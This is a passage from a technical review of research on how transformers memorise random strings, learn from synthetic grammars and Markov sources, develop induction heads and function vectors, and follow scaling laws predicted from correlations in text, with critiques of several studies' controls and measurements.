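$$a = \frac{\beta}{\beta+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues measured a at about 0.7 in the 12-layer networks and 0.85 in the one-layer networks, which gives β values of about 2.3 and 5.7. With a = 0.7, a string ten times rarer needs a fifth as many presentations, so the network memorises it after about twice as many steps. Doubling the training time multiplies the amount stored per presentation by about 5 in the 12-layer networks and about 50 in the one-layer ones. Within each design, the same exponent fitted networks of all sizes. In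 larger networks, the number of presentations needed kept falling up to higher ranks, so memorisation kept speeding up for longer.

The values of β are rough. When a is close to 1, a small error in a changes β a lot. If a were 0.9 instead of 0.85, β would be 9. The derivation also leaves out forgetting and assumes each string is presented many times, so it doesn't cover strings memorised after one or two presentations.

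A simpler process could also produce much of this pattern. If a network stores almost nothing for the first t₀ steps and then memorises at a constant rate, it memorises string k at step t₀ + ck for some constant c, and the number of presentations is proportional to t₀/k + c. This number falls with an exponent of 1 and then levels off, so a single power law fitted across the bend would have an exponent somewhat below 1. A larger network with a smaller c would level off at a higher rank. The one-layer exponent of 0.85 is close enough to 1 that this is a serious alternative, though 0.7 fits it less well. Nguyen and colleagues report no exponent for the strings learned after the switch, when the delay should be over.

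Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found this form in convolutional networks trained on pictures with true labels, pictures with random labels, and random pixels in place of pictures. With a constant batch size and learning rate, the networks needed about c + b/n passes to reach 95% accuracy on n training images, with b about 75,000 in all three conditions. The total number of presentations was therefore about cn + b, a fixed number plus a constant number per image. Larger datasets needed fewer passes even when the data had no structure, but this advantage disappeared for the larger sets of random pixels when batch size and learning rate increased with the dataset.

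### Where the network stores the strings

To locate the memories, Nguyen and colleagues swapped weights between two saved versions of the same one-layer network, one from just before the switch and one from the end of training, 40,000 steps later. The later version predicted the new strings well but had forgotten the old ones. The researchers combined its attention weights with the earlier version's MLP weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old strings with above-chance accuracy.

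Restoring the old MLP brought back some of the lost memory, so the MLP weights must hold information about particular strings. The test doesn't rule out that the attention weights hold some too, because the later attention weights developed from the earlier ones and might still have contained something about the old strings. The reverse hybrid, with the old attention and the new MLP, would help to settle this, but they report only the hybrid with the old MLP.

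Other tests indicate what attention contributes. Nguyen and colleagues gave the network 1,000 new strings and trained linear classifiers to identify each string from the network's internal activations. Classifiers that used the attention output were more than 80% accurate, while those that used the MLP output were well below 50%. They also copied the network at intervals during training, froze the copies' attention weights and trained only their MLPs on new strings. Copies from later in training learned the new strings better, especially in larger networks.

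Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that attention learns a general code for identifying a string from its opening bits, and the MLP learns how each string continues. New strings can use the same code, which would explain the faster learning after the switch. Larger networks can pass more information from attention to the MLP, which would explain why they memorise faster. A simplified mathematical model with this division of labour built in also learned faster after a switch, and the speed-up was larger with more heads. This is evidence that the division of labour is enough to produce the effect, but not that transformers rely on it.

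Part of this mechanism may come from structure that remained in the data. Every string was 100 bits long and started at the first position, and the attention heads learned to read from fixed positions. A passage on a web page can start anywhere in a training sequence. Starting the strings at random positions would test whether the effect depends on this alignment.

### Meaning, model size and frequency

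The experiment shows that larger models can memorise faster without understanding text better, but meaning may still help when the data are text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models on data with new passages inserted, either intact or with their tokens shuffled. With one exception, the models memorised longer stretches of the intact passages. After seeing a passage once in a batch of 128 sequences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced, at its peak, an average of about 12 tokens if the passage was intact and 5 if it was shuffled. With larger batches, it reproduced less of the intact passages. Models that had trained for longer beforehand memorised more of both kinds, so general practice may help as well as the structure of the text.

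Larger models don't always memorise faster. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models may memorise a dataset later than smaller ones when its patterns are weak or absent. The learning rate could explain some of these reversals. Nguyen and colleagues used the same rate for every model size, and their largest networks failed to converge. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), two models with 70 billion parameters memorised 47% and 67% of a set of documents after six passes, but a model with 405 billion parameters learned them more slowly. The study suggests that the largest model needed different training settings.

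The main runs also used skewed frequencies, which had affected in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' image experiments. Nguyen and colleagues also trained 12-layer networks on 10,000 equally likely strings. Larger networks again reached a lower loss and higher accuracy, so skew isn't necessary for that result. But the results cover only the end of training, not how many presentations were needed to memorise each string. These runs also didn't include a switch to new strings or the one-layer design, so they don't show whether a transformer trained from scratch would learn to memorise faster without the skew.

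Speicher and colleagues provide some evidence that it might. They gave every string the same number of passes, and Pythia-1B still became faster. But that model had already trained on a large amount of text, in which word frequencies are themselves roughly Zipfian.

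## Adding nested structure and choosing a fair control

Coin flips have no structure, and in a Markov chain each symbol depends only on the few before it. Human language also has nested structure. In "the dog that the cat chased barked", a clause separates "dog" from its verb, and that clause could contain another. To generate sequences with this property, researchers use a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of weighted rules for rewriting symbols. The generator begins with one nonterminal, the start symbol, and keeps replacing nonterminals until only terminals, the symbols that can appear in the finished string, are left.

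### A small grammar

This grammar has one nonterminal, S, and three rules:

- S becomes (S) with probability 0.3.
- S becomes [S] with probability 0.3.
- S becomes x with probability 0.4.

The generator might write `S`, then `(S)`, `([S])`, `([(S)])` and finally `([(x)])`. The probability of this string is the product of the probabilities of the four rules used, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0108.

Before the x, the three rule probabilities limit how well any predictor can do. After the x, every symbol is certain given the opening brackets, because brackets close in the reverse of the order in which they opened. The predictor therefore has to remember the opening brackets. In the string ( [ [ x ] ] ), the last bracket matches the first, six places back. A Markov chain of order four uses only the preceding four symbols, [ x ] ], to predict that last bracket. The complete string [ [ x ] ] ends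 with the same four symbols, so they don't determine whether another bracket is due. A higher-order chain has the same problem with more deeply nested strings.

A grammar can also include hidden choices that govern long spans. For example, a rule applied near the start might determine whether the text is a weather report or a match report, and every later sentence would depend on that choice. The reader can infer the choice only from the words. This doesn't require nesting, since a hidden Markov model that picks a topic at the start and never leaves it does the same.

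The probability of applying a rule depends only on the nonterminal it rewrites, an assumption stated in *Designing Statistical Language Learners*. Under this strict limit, for example, a grammar with a single rule joining noun phrases to verb phrases can't make dogs likelier to bark than cats. Jumelet and Zuidema, who give this example, eased the limit in their own grammar by splitting 96 nonterminals into 718 more specialised ones. Similarly, a grammar can keep to one topic by having a separate copy of its symbols for each topic.

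### Three mechanisms and two corpora

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) propose that hierarchy in the training data explains three mechanisms found in language models. They trained identical transformers on either a corpus generated by a grammar or one generated by an n-gram source, a Markov chain in which each token depends on the previous n − 1. The transformers had 17 million parameters, 16 layers and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, and trained on 10 billion tokens. They compared these models with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model trained on natural text.

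One of the mechanisms is the induction head. The test for it was to give the network a random sequence followed by an exact repeat, and measure how strongly each head attended to the matching place in the first copy.

A function vector is an activation that carries a task from examples to a new query. Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals. An experimenter copies an attention activation from that prompt into the network while it processes a new country with no examples. If the score of the correct capital rises, the activation has carried the task to the new query.

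In the Hydra effect, later layers compensate for a layer that an experimenter has removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described it in a 7-billion-parameter language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, partly making up for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The model had been trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

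In the grammar-trained network, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 6,000 training steps, and function vectors strengthened at about the same time. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, so this happened after roughly 3 billion tokens, a little under a third of the training. The induction curve resembled OLMo-1B's. Rohweder and colleagues also report a Hydra effect in both networks, in the deeper layers early in training and in the middle layers later. The n-gram network showed no induction heads, function vectors or Hydra effect.

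They then tested whether the grammar-trained network represented the parse tree, the record of which rules produced which words. They fitted a linear map to the network's word vectors so that distances between the mapped vectors would match distances in the tree. In layers 5 to 10, the map recovered about 90% of the tree's links. By about 4,000 training steps, the network had learned which tokens were grammatical. The tree geometry improved later, around the time the other mechanisms developed.

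That timing is suggestive, but many things may change in a network at the same stage of training. The paper also describes the loss curves inconsistently. Its text links two sharp drops in loss to the grammar network's two stages of learning, but the loss plot's caption attributes the drops to the n-gram network and a steady decline to the grammar network.

### Two doubtful measurements

Rohweder and colleagues tested for induction heads that match contexts of one to ten tokens, and the ten curves overlapped exactly. They overlapped because the matching place in a repeated random sequence is the same distance back whether a head compares one token or ten. Changing the context length in the scoring formula only removes the first few positions from the average. The curves are therefore not evidence that the heads match long contexts.

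Rohweder and colleagues' Hydra measure is a more serious problem. They remove one layer, measure how far the correct token's score falls at a later layer, and count any fall as a Hydra effect. Suppose layer A adds 3 to the score and layer B adds 1. If B doesn't react when A is removed, the score falls by 3. If B compensates by adding 3 instead of 1, the score falls by only 1. More compensation therefore gives a smaller value, and full compensation gives zero. McGrath and colleagues instead measured the later layer's own contribution before and after the removal, which would rise from 1 to 3 in this example. Rohweder and colleagues' results show that neighbouring layers in the grammar network depend on each other, but not that they compensate for each other.

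### What the n-gram corpus lacks

The main claim rests on the difference between the two corpora. Rohweder and colleagues describe them as similar in token distribution, vocabulary use and short-range dependence, so that anything extra in the grammar-trained network must come from the grammar's structure. But in their n-gram source, the probability of token t after a history h is

$$P(t\mid h)\propto\frac{1}{(t+1)^{\alpha_h}}.$$

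The history affects only the exponent α_h, so token 0 is the most likely after every history, token 1 is second, and so on through the vocabulary. The settings in the appendix confirm this, since they give the exponents a mean of 2.0 and a minimum of 1.2 but include nothing that reorders the tokens. Token 0 has a probability of 0.23 when the exponent is 1.2, 0.61 when it is 2 and 0.83 when it is 3.

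An induction head would be almost useless on this corpus, because the best guess is always token 0. The exponents are also the same throughout the corpus, so no document has its own statistics for a network to learn in context.

The grammar corpus differs in many ways besides nesting. Its words belong to classes (subjects, verbs, objects and connectors), and each document has its own ranking of the words within the main classes. If 30% of the vocabulary are subjects, as the settings suggest, the most common subject in a document fills about 16% of the subject positions. Subjects make up a quarter of all tokens, so that word accounts for about 4% of the text.

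| Property | N-gram corpus | Grammar corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token | Always token 0 | Depends on word class and document |
| Share of the commonest word | About 57%, averaged over histories | About 4% within a document |
| Word classes | None | Subjects, verbs, objects, connectors |
| Differences between documents | None | Each has its own word rankings |
| Nesting | None | Assertions inside assertions |

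Any of these differences could explain why only the grammar-trained network developed induction heads and function vectors. The experiment is evidence that the combination is sufficient to produce them in this network, but it can't isolate the effect of hierarchy.

### How much nesting the grammar produces

The grammar's output shows much less nesting than its rules contain. A document consists of sections, a section of paragraphs and a paragraph of sentences, but a network cannot learn the section and paragraph levels, because no token marks where a section or paragraph begins and the choice of words does not depend on either level.

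Within a sentence, an assertion can be either a subject, a verb and an object, or two assertions joined by a connector. The second rule is recursive, but it only produces strings of the form subject, verb, object, connector, subject, verb, object and so on, where no clause interrupts another. A simple chain that moves from one word class to the next can produce the same sequences, and the tree affects only how often each sentence length occurs.

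This also weakens the parse-tree result. Four joined assertions can be bracketed in five ways, all equally likely whatever the words are, so no network could tell which one the generator used. Much of the high score presumably comes from links inside clauses, which a network could represent using only word order. A useful baseline would be the score from linking each word to its neighbour.

The per-document word rankings, by contrast, are easy to detect in the text. A document has at least 200 sentences of four or more tokens, so it is longer than the network's 512-token window. A single hidden variable can therefore govern everything in the window. A network that infers from the early sentences which verbs are common in a document will predict the later ones better. This variable is the main alternative to nesting as an explanation for the results.

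### A theory that doesn't need nesting

Rohweder and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If a hidden variable z influences the whole sequence, the best prediction is

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_z P(z\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid z),$$

so a good predictor must infer z from the past, however far back the evidence lies. Their main assumptions about the data are that z can govern arbitrarily long spans and that separate stretches of text provide independent evidence about it. They further assume that the network adds up the outputs of its components and that training tends to spread the work among them. From this they conclude that several components will carry information about z, and that one can substitute for another after a removal. They acknowledge that nobody has proved the assumption about training for transformers in general.

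This argument doesn't require nesting. A source could draw a new coin for each string, with an unknown probability of heads, and toss it repeatedly. This source satisfies all the assumptions about the data, because the coin's bias governs the entire string and separate stretches give independent evidence about it. Yet the best predictor only has to count heads and tails, so the assumptions don't guarantee induction heads either. The step to the Hydra effect is also incomplete, because two components can carry the same information without either contributing more when the other is removed.

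Rohweder and colleagues claim only that hierarchy is sufficient for these mechanisms. It isn't necessary for induction heads, because Edelman and colleagues found them in networks trained on unnested Markov chains. Each sequence had its own transition table, which is another hidden variable that lasts for the whole sequence.

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, give a theoretical reason to distinguish nesting from sharing. They extend a context-free grammar so that different branches of a tree can share a value, and one operation can apply to a series of items. For instance, a document might name the capital of one country after another. They then consider an ideal predictor with unlimited training data, which completes the first example in a prompt, then the second with the first as context, and so on up to n examples. They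 prove that its total number of errors is at most a constant times

$$R_n + D,$$

where D is the size of the grammar's description of the task and Rₙ measures how much more complicated it is to repeat an operation n times than to perform it once. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls towards zero as examples accumulate. In a pure context-free grammar Rₙ is infinite for more than one example, so the theorem guarantees nothing. That isn't proof that a network would fail to learn in context from such a grammar, but the guarantee comes from the shared operations that the extension adds.

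An expanded version of Rohweder and colleagues' paper includes a smaller experiment with better controls. It compares ten pairs of six-layer networks, with the same random seed and settings within each pair. One network in each pair is trained on a hierarchical source and the other on a flat source. Each hierarchical sequence has 128 tokens in 16 segments, with a global hidden state for the whole sequence and local states beneath it. But the paper lists global and local states only for the hierarchical source, so any difference between the networks could come from the persistent global state alone.

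### Generators that separate nesting from persistence

Two changes to the original experiment would test the rival explanations. The first keeps the word classes and per-document rankings but replaces the grammar with a chain over word classes. The second keeps the grammar but uses the same rankings in every document. If persistence is the cause, induction heads and function vectors should still form after the first change but not after the second.

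The n-gram source also needs fixing. Giving every history its own shuffled ranking of the tokens would make the next token depend properly on the history, without adding nesting or differences between documents.

Testing the effect of nesting requires centre-embedded clauses, which sit in the middle of another clause. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, studied this using question formation and tense inflection. Their models learned hierarchical rules if the training data included centre embedding, while simpler data encouraged shortcuts based on word order, like those of an n-gram model. Venant and Suzuki (2025), in *On the relative impact of categorical and semantic information*, compared centre embedding with selectional restrictions, which limit the words that can go together. In networks designed to infer trees, multiple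 centre embedding encouraged self-embedding structures more strongly than selectional restrictions alone. Both studies suggest that centre embedding affects which rules a model learns, but learning those rules is a different outcome from developing induction heads or function vectors.

A generator for those mechanisms could use 100 subjects and 100 verbs, with each subject assigned a different partner verb:

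1. Choose the number of subject-verb pairs in the sentence.
2. Draw each subject with equal probability. Give it its partner verb 80% of the time and a random verb otherwise.
3. Arrange the pairs in one of the three orders below and mark the end of the sentence.
4. Either keep the same partners for the whole corpus or draw new partners for every document.

| Order | Sentence with three pairs |
|---|---|
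| Flat | s₁ v₁ s₂ v₂ s₃ v₃ |
| Crossed | s₁ s₂ s₃ v₁ v₂ v₃ |
| Nested | s₁ s₂ s₃ v₃ v₂ v₁ |

This gives six corpora in which all subjects are equally common, as are all verbs. Converting one order into another loses no information, so a document's total uncertainty doesn't depend on the order. The crossed and nested sentences also have the same average distance from a subject to its verb (three places in the table), so comparing them separates the effect of nesting from that of average distance.

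When partners are permanent, a network can store the pairs in its weights, leaving about 2.0 bits of uncertainty in each verb. When each document has new partners, the verb has 6.6 bits of uncertainty the first time a subject appears, but the network can predict it better later by looking back in the document. New partners add at most 525 bits of uncertainty to each document, the information needed to specify all 100 pairs.

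If new partners produce the mechanisms in all three orders and permanent partners don't, persistence is the better explanation. If the mechanisms appear in the nested corpora but not the crossed ones, nesting matters. The mechanisms might also need both persistence and nesting. Nesting always involves a little persistence, because the first subject stays relevant until its verb appears, so this design can remove persistence between sentences but not within them.

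The standard induction test could miss some of the learning. In a flat sentence, the verb usually comes right after its subject, where an ordinary induction head would find it. In a nested sentence, another subject often comes next, so the network has to find the verb elsewhere. Experimenters should also compare the network's predictions with those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, because this comparison would detect the learning whatever mechanism the network uses. A grammar with a fixed number of levels, such as the random hierarchy model in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), would also let them vary the depth of the tree.

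## Predicting learning curves from the correlations in the data

When a language model trains on more text, its loss usually falls as a power of the amount of text. This regularity is called a scaling law:

$$L(P) - H_\infty \approx A\,P^{-\alpha}.$$

P is the amount of training data and H∞ is the entropy rate, the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest, the excess loss, shrinks as P grows. With α = 0.185, for example, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much text. Developers use such curves to plan large training runs, but the curves don't explain why α has the value it has. One attempt to explain it began with an artificial grammar.

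### A tree with random rules

The random hierarchy model is a grammar whose tree always has the same shape. The generator draws a root symbol, replaces it with s symbols from the level below, replaces each of those in the same way, and stops after a fixed number of levels. Every level has v possible symbols, and every symbol has m equally likely rules for replacing it. The experimenter draws the rules at random once, such that no two symbols can produce the same group of s symbols, and uses them for the whole corpus.

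*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies a case with v = 32, s = 2 and m = 8. Each of the 32 symbols at a level produces 8 pairs, so only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs occur, and all the structure comes from the missing pairs. With m = 32, every pair would occur and the tokens would be independent.

A tree with three levels gives a string of eight tokens. The last token is related to the others in three ways:

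- Token 7 has the same parent as token 8.
- Tokens 5 and 6 have the same grandparent as token 8, but a different parent.
- Tokens 1 to 4 share only the root with token 8.

The correlation with the last token therefore takes three values, one at distance 1, a lower one at distances 2 and 3, and the lowest at distances 4 to 7. Cagnetta and Wyart measure it by comparing how often two tokens occur together with how often they would if they were independent, and taking the root mean square over all pairs of tokens. If the lowest common ancestor is at level ℓ, this is approximately

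$$C_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-m/v^{s-1}}{v^3\,m^{2\ell-1}}}.$$

Each extra level puts two more random choices between the tokens, one on each side of the tree, and each choice has m options. The squared correlation falls by a factor of m², so the correlation falls by a factor of m, which is 8 here.

### Power laws from trees, exponentials from chains

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, use a simpler binary tree to show how distance affects correlation. There are only two symbols, and each child tends to copy its parent. If it copies with probability 0.9, parent and child have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation between two tokens is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for every link on the path between them. The table compares this tree with a two-state Markov chain that has the same correlation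 between neighbours:

| Distance | Links through the tree | Correlation in the tree | Correlation in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.26 |
| 4–7 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.04 |
| 64–127 | 14 | 0.04 | below 10⁻¹² |

In the chain, the influence of one symbol on another has to pass through every symbol between them, so doubling the distance squares the correlation. In the tree it passes through the common ancestor, and doubling the distance adds only two links. The number of links is about 2 log₂ t at distance t, and

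$$0.8^{\,2\log_2 t} = t^{-0.64}.$$

The decay is exponential in the number of links but a power law in the distance along the string. Giving the chain a longer but finite memory only delays its exponential decay. In the random hierarchy model, the same argument gives C(t) ≈ t^(−β) with β = log m / log s, or 3 for the settings above. C(t) still falls in steps, and the power law describes their overall slope.

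### How much context a training set reveals

A network learns from a finite sample, in which weak correlations are indistinguishable from chance. If a given pair of tokens has a probability of about 1/v², then its share of P training sequences fluctuates by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/v^2}{P}} = \frac{1}{v\sqrt{P}}.$$

A correlation smaller than this is lost in the noise. Setting C_ℓ equal to the noise gives the number of sequences needed to detect correlations through an ancestor at level ℓ:

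$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-m/v^{s-1}}.$$

For v = 32, s = 2 and m = 8 the thresholds are:

| Usable context (tokens) | Sequences needed | Possible last tokens, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

This grammar can generate 67 million different strings, so a network could use the full context after seeing at most 2% of them, too few for memorisation to be enough. Cagnetta and Wyart argue that the network can discover the hidden symbols. All the pairs that one parent can produce have the same correlation with the last token, so a learner can treat them as interchangeable and represent them by their parent. It can then do the same with pairs of parents.

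The transformers' loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted training-set sizes. With a shorter context, the loss stopped falling at the step corresponding to that context length, which is good evidence that each step came from using more context. A separate test on convolutional networks changed the rule that expanded a hidden symbol but kept the symbol itself. The networks' internal representations stopped responding to this change at about the predicted training-set sizes, so the networks had learned the hidden symbols. There is no proof that training must follow this route, and the learning curves differed somewhat between architectures.

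For any source whose correlation falls as t^(−β), the usable context t* is the distance at which the correlation meets the noise:

$$(t^*)^{-\beta} \approx P^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t^* \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Doubling the usable context takes 2^(2β) times as much data, a factor of 64 in this grammar. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the same relation holds for real text, and tested it on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, one character at a time. For Shakespeare, β was about 1.4, so doubling the context should take about seven times as much data. As predicted, networks with longer context windows kept improving up to larger training sets. However, the relation explained only where the curves flatten, and the slope α still had to be taken from the learning curves.

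The argument also assumes that a network finds distant structure through correlations between pairs of tokens. This assumption fails for the random-random-XOR source, where every pair of symbols is independent. The formula would give no usable context for any amount of data, yet a transformer learned to predict the source.

### Predicting the slope for real text

To get from usable context to loss, one also needs to know how much a longer context improves prediction. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, therefore add a second statistic, the conditional entropy Hₙ, which is the average uncertainty about the next token given the previous n. They assume that both statistics follow power laws:

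$$H_n - H_\infty \approx n^{-\gamma}, \qquad C(n) \approx n^{-\beta}.$$

If a network makes nearly the best use of the context available to it, its loss is about Hₙ with n equal to the usable context P^(1/(2β)). Substituting gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \approx P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

They obtained β by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, subtracting the number expected by chance, and measuring the strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Counting doesn't work for γ because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they trained transformers with about 98 million parameters and recorded the loss at each context length. This loss can't be lower than Hₙ, and for short contexts it had almost stopped falling as they added data, so they fitted γ to the losses at those lengths.

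Their corpora were TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, and WikiText. The errors on the predictions are one standard error, and the observed ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
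| Observed α, five smallest training sets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Observed α, all training sets fitted | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

On TinyStories, these values mean that doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about a fifth of the excess loss.

Here the theory gives a number before anyone fits the learning curve, and that number could easily have been wrong by a factor of two. This is a much stronger test than showing that two curves look alike. Rohweder and colleagues, for instance, compared the growth of induction heads in a grammar-trained network with their growth in OLMo-1B, but many sources could produce a curve of that general shape, and the comparison made no numerical prediction.

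The theory also predicts that the learning curves for all context lengths n should coincide if the loss at each length is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of data is divided by n^(2β). The curves very nearly coincided, and the match got visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range. They also checked the assumption that networks use the available context well. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its floor faster than the overall learning curve fell, as the theory requires.

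The prediction depends partly on the networks, because γ is estimated from their losses. But other architectures, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, gave similar values, so γ seems to be mainly a property of the text. The WikiText result is weaker because its γ is estimated from three points and its correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond. The two predicted slopes also differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so the experiment hardly tests whether the theory can predict differences between corpora.

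For one network, a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves coincided best with β around 0.65. That would predict a slope of 0.25, but the model's learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also note that even their largest training sets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of over 100,000.

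We can change γ and β separately in the random hierarchy model, but not in natural text. For a deep tree with s = 2, the results of Cagnetta and Wyart imply β = log₂ m and γ = log₂(v/m). Increasing v from 32 to 64 with m = 8 should therefore leave β at 3 and raise γ from 2 to 3, which would change the slope from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Scaling laws without long-range structure

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found power-law learning curves on data with no power laws. They built a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 50,000 edges, and generated sequences by walking from node to node, choosing uniformly among the current node's outgoing edges at each step. The walk is a first-order Markov chain, so its correlations decay exponentially. The loss of two-layer transformers still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75.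 A power law fitted the curves with a mean squared error about 24 times smaller than an exponential did.

Adding power laws to the data made little difference. A graph in which a few nodes have very many connections gave broadly similar results.

A learning curve can follow a power law even when the data has no long-range structure. Suppose a simple learner estimates each transition probability by counting. The variance of its estimates is proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of tokens, and its excess loss is proportional to that variance. The excess loss therefore follows a power law in D with exponent 1, caused only by sampling noise. The transformers improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75 that has no theoretical explanation yet.

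These results don't contradict the formula γ/(2β), because it covers a different case. Cagnetta and colleagues divide the excess loss into a part due to limited context and a part due to poor use of the available context. On a random walk, one token of context is enough, so the first part is zero and all the excess loss belongs to the second, whose exponent the theory doesn't predict. The random walks do show that a power-law learning curve alone is not enough to infer long-range correlations in the data.

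Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards language in stages. They trained two-layer transformers on a Markov chain built from the pair frequencies of a web corpus, on text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and on the corpus itself:

| Training data | Exponent for amount of data | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of token pairs | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
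| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The exponent for the amount of data varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between model sizes, so its decline down the table is not much larger than that variation. Richer data mostly changed how much a larger model helped. If long-range correlation sets the data exponent for real text, it is odd that a chain without such correlation has nearly the same exponent, though two different mechanisms could happen to give similar values.

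### A disagreement about the size of the exponent

The two studies disagree about how fast the loss falls on real text. Barkeshli and colleagues find an exponent of about 0.4, while Cagnetta and colleagues find 0.14 to 0.19. The studies use different corpora, networks and fitting methods. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss and subtract it, and warn that skipping this step can reduce the fitted exponent by more than half. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to fit the raw loss.

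The prediction can still match the observation when the constant is left out. If half the loss at some point is irreducible, the raw curve there has half the true slope, whether the loss is plotted against context length to get γ or against the amount of data to get α. Both exponents would be too small by about the same factor, and the formula would still hold. But for the true slope on WikiText to be 0.4, γ would have to be about 0.75 instead of 0.265.

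A different measurement gives a rough estimate of γ without estimating the constant. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports how much information two neighbouring stretches of text carry about each other. If Hₙ approaches its limit as n^(−γ), this information grows as the length of the stretches to the power 1 − γ, and the entropy rate cancels out. The measured powers were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers, which implies a γ between 0.34 and 0.44. With β near 0.9, the slope would be about 0.19 to 0.24. This is only a rough check, because the values of β come from other corpora, but it suggests that the raw fits are somewhat too low, though not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

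Part of the rest may come from the 50-token windows that Barkeshli and colleagues used. A short window makes the loss level off early, at a higher floor, and subtracting a higher floor makes the remaining curve steeper. But short windows can't be the whole explanation, because the average exponent was again 0.41 when the group refitted the data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which used much larger models.

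In the same measurements of neighbouring stretches, the power law held over three orders of magnitude in length with no sign of levelling off. This suggests that at least the part of the theory about entropy holds for contexts much longer than a few tens of tokens.

### Where the long-range correlation comes from

The formula uses a value of β measured from the text and doesn't explain why text has long-range correlations. In physics, power-law correlations often appear at a critical point, the boundary between order and disorder. Some researchers have suggested that language models produce such correlations only near a particular sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens.

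Kühn and Rosenow tested whether a tree needs such tuning. They calculated the exact next-token probabilities for a ten-level grammar, rescaled them to different temperatures and generated strings of 1,024 tokens. Higher temperatures made the correlations weaker and their decay steeper, but a power law described the decay at every temperature they tried. The evidence is weakest at high temperatures, where as few as three levels of the tree could be distinguished from the noise. Other researchers have reported signs of a critical temperature in GPT-2 and Pythia. Kühn and Rosenow don't rule out a critical temperature there, because natural language and trained models may contain dependencies that a fixed tree lacks.

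A tree is therefore sufficient but not necessary for power-law correlations. Heavy-tailed run lengths also produce them, without any hierarchy. Hidden variables that change slowly, such as the topic of a document, may also produce them.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, looked for such variables inside networks. They measured how the similarity between a layer's activations at two positions in a text falls with the distance between them. In a transformer trained on the random hierarchy model, the similarity fell in steps that matched the spans of the hidden symbols. In the fourth layer, symbols that the network continued to represent across their spans accounted for 55 to 95% of the similarity.

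The hidden variables behind real text are unknown, so for five language models trained on it, the study used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Layers whose features stayed active for longer also had stronger long-range similarity. Removing one persistent feature from the earlier positions lowered the similarity by 3 to 13%, while removing a briefly active one lowered it by less than 1%. Some of that difference follows from the measure itself, because two activations that share a feature must become less similar when one of them loses it. The experiment also didn't test whether the network's predictions depend on these features.

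Persistence and hierarchy are hard to separate here for the same reason as in the comparison of grammar and n-gram corpora. In the random hierarchy model, a symbol high in the tree persists because it governs many tokens. A feature that stays active for a hundred words of real text could represent the top of such a tree or just a topic that hasn't changed.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a synthetic source whose hidden nodes update at different rates and whose long-range dependence resembles that of natural languages. Forcing every node to update at the same rate reduced this dependence by 18%, so the slow nodes contribute to it but don't account for most of it.

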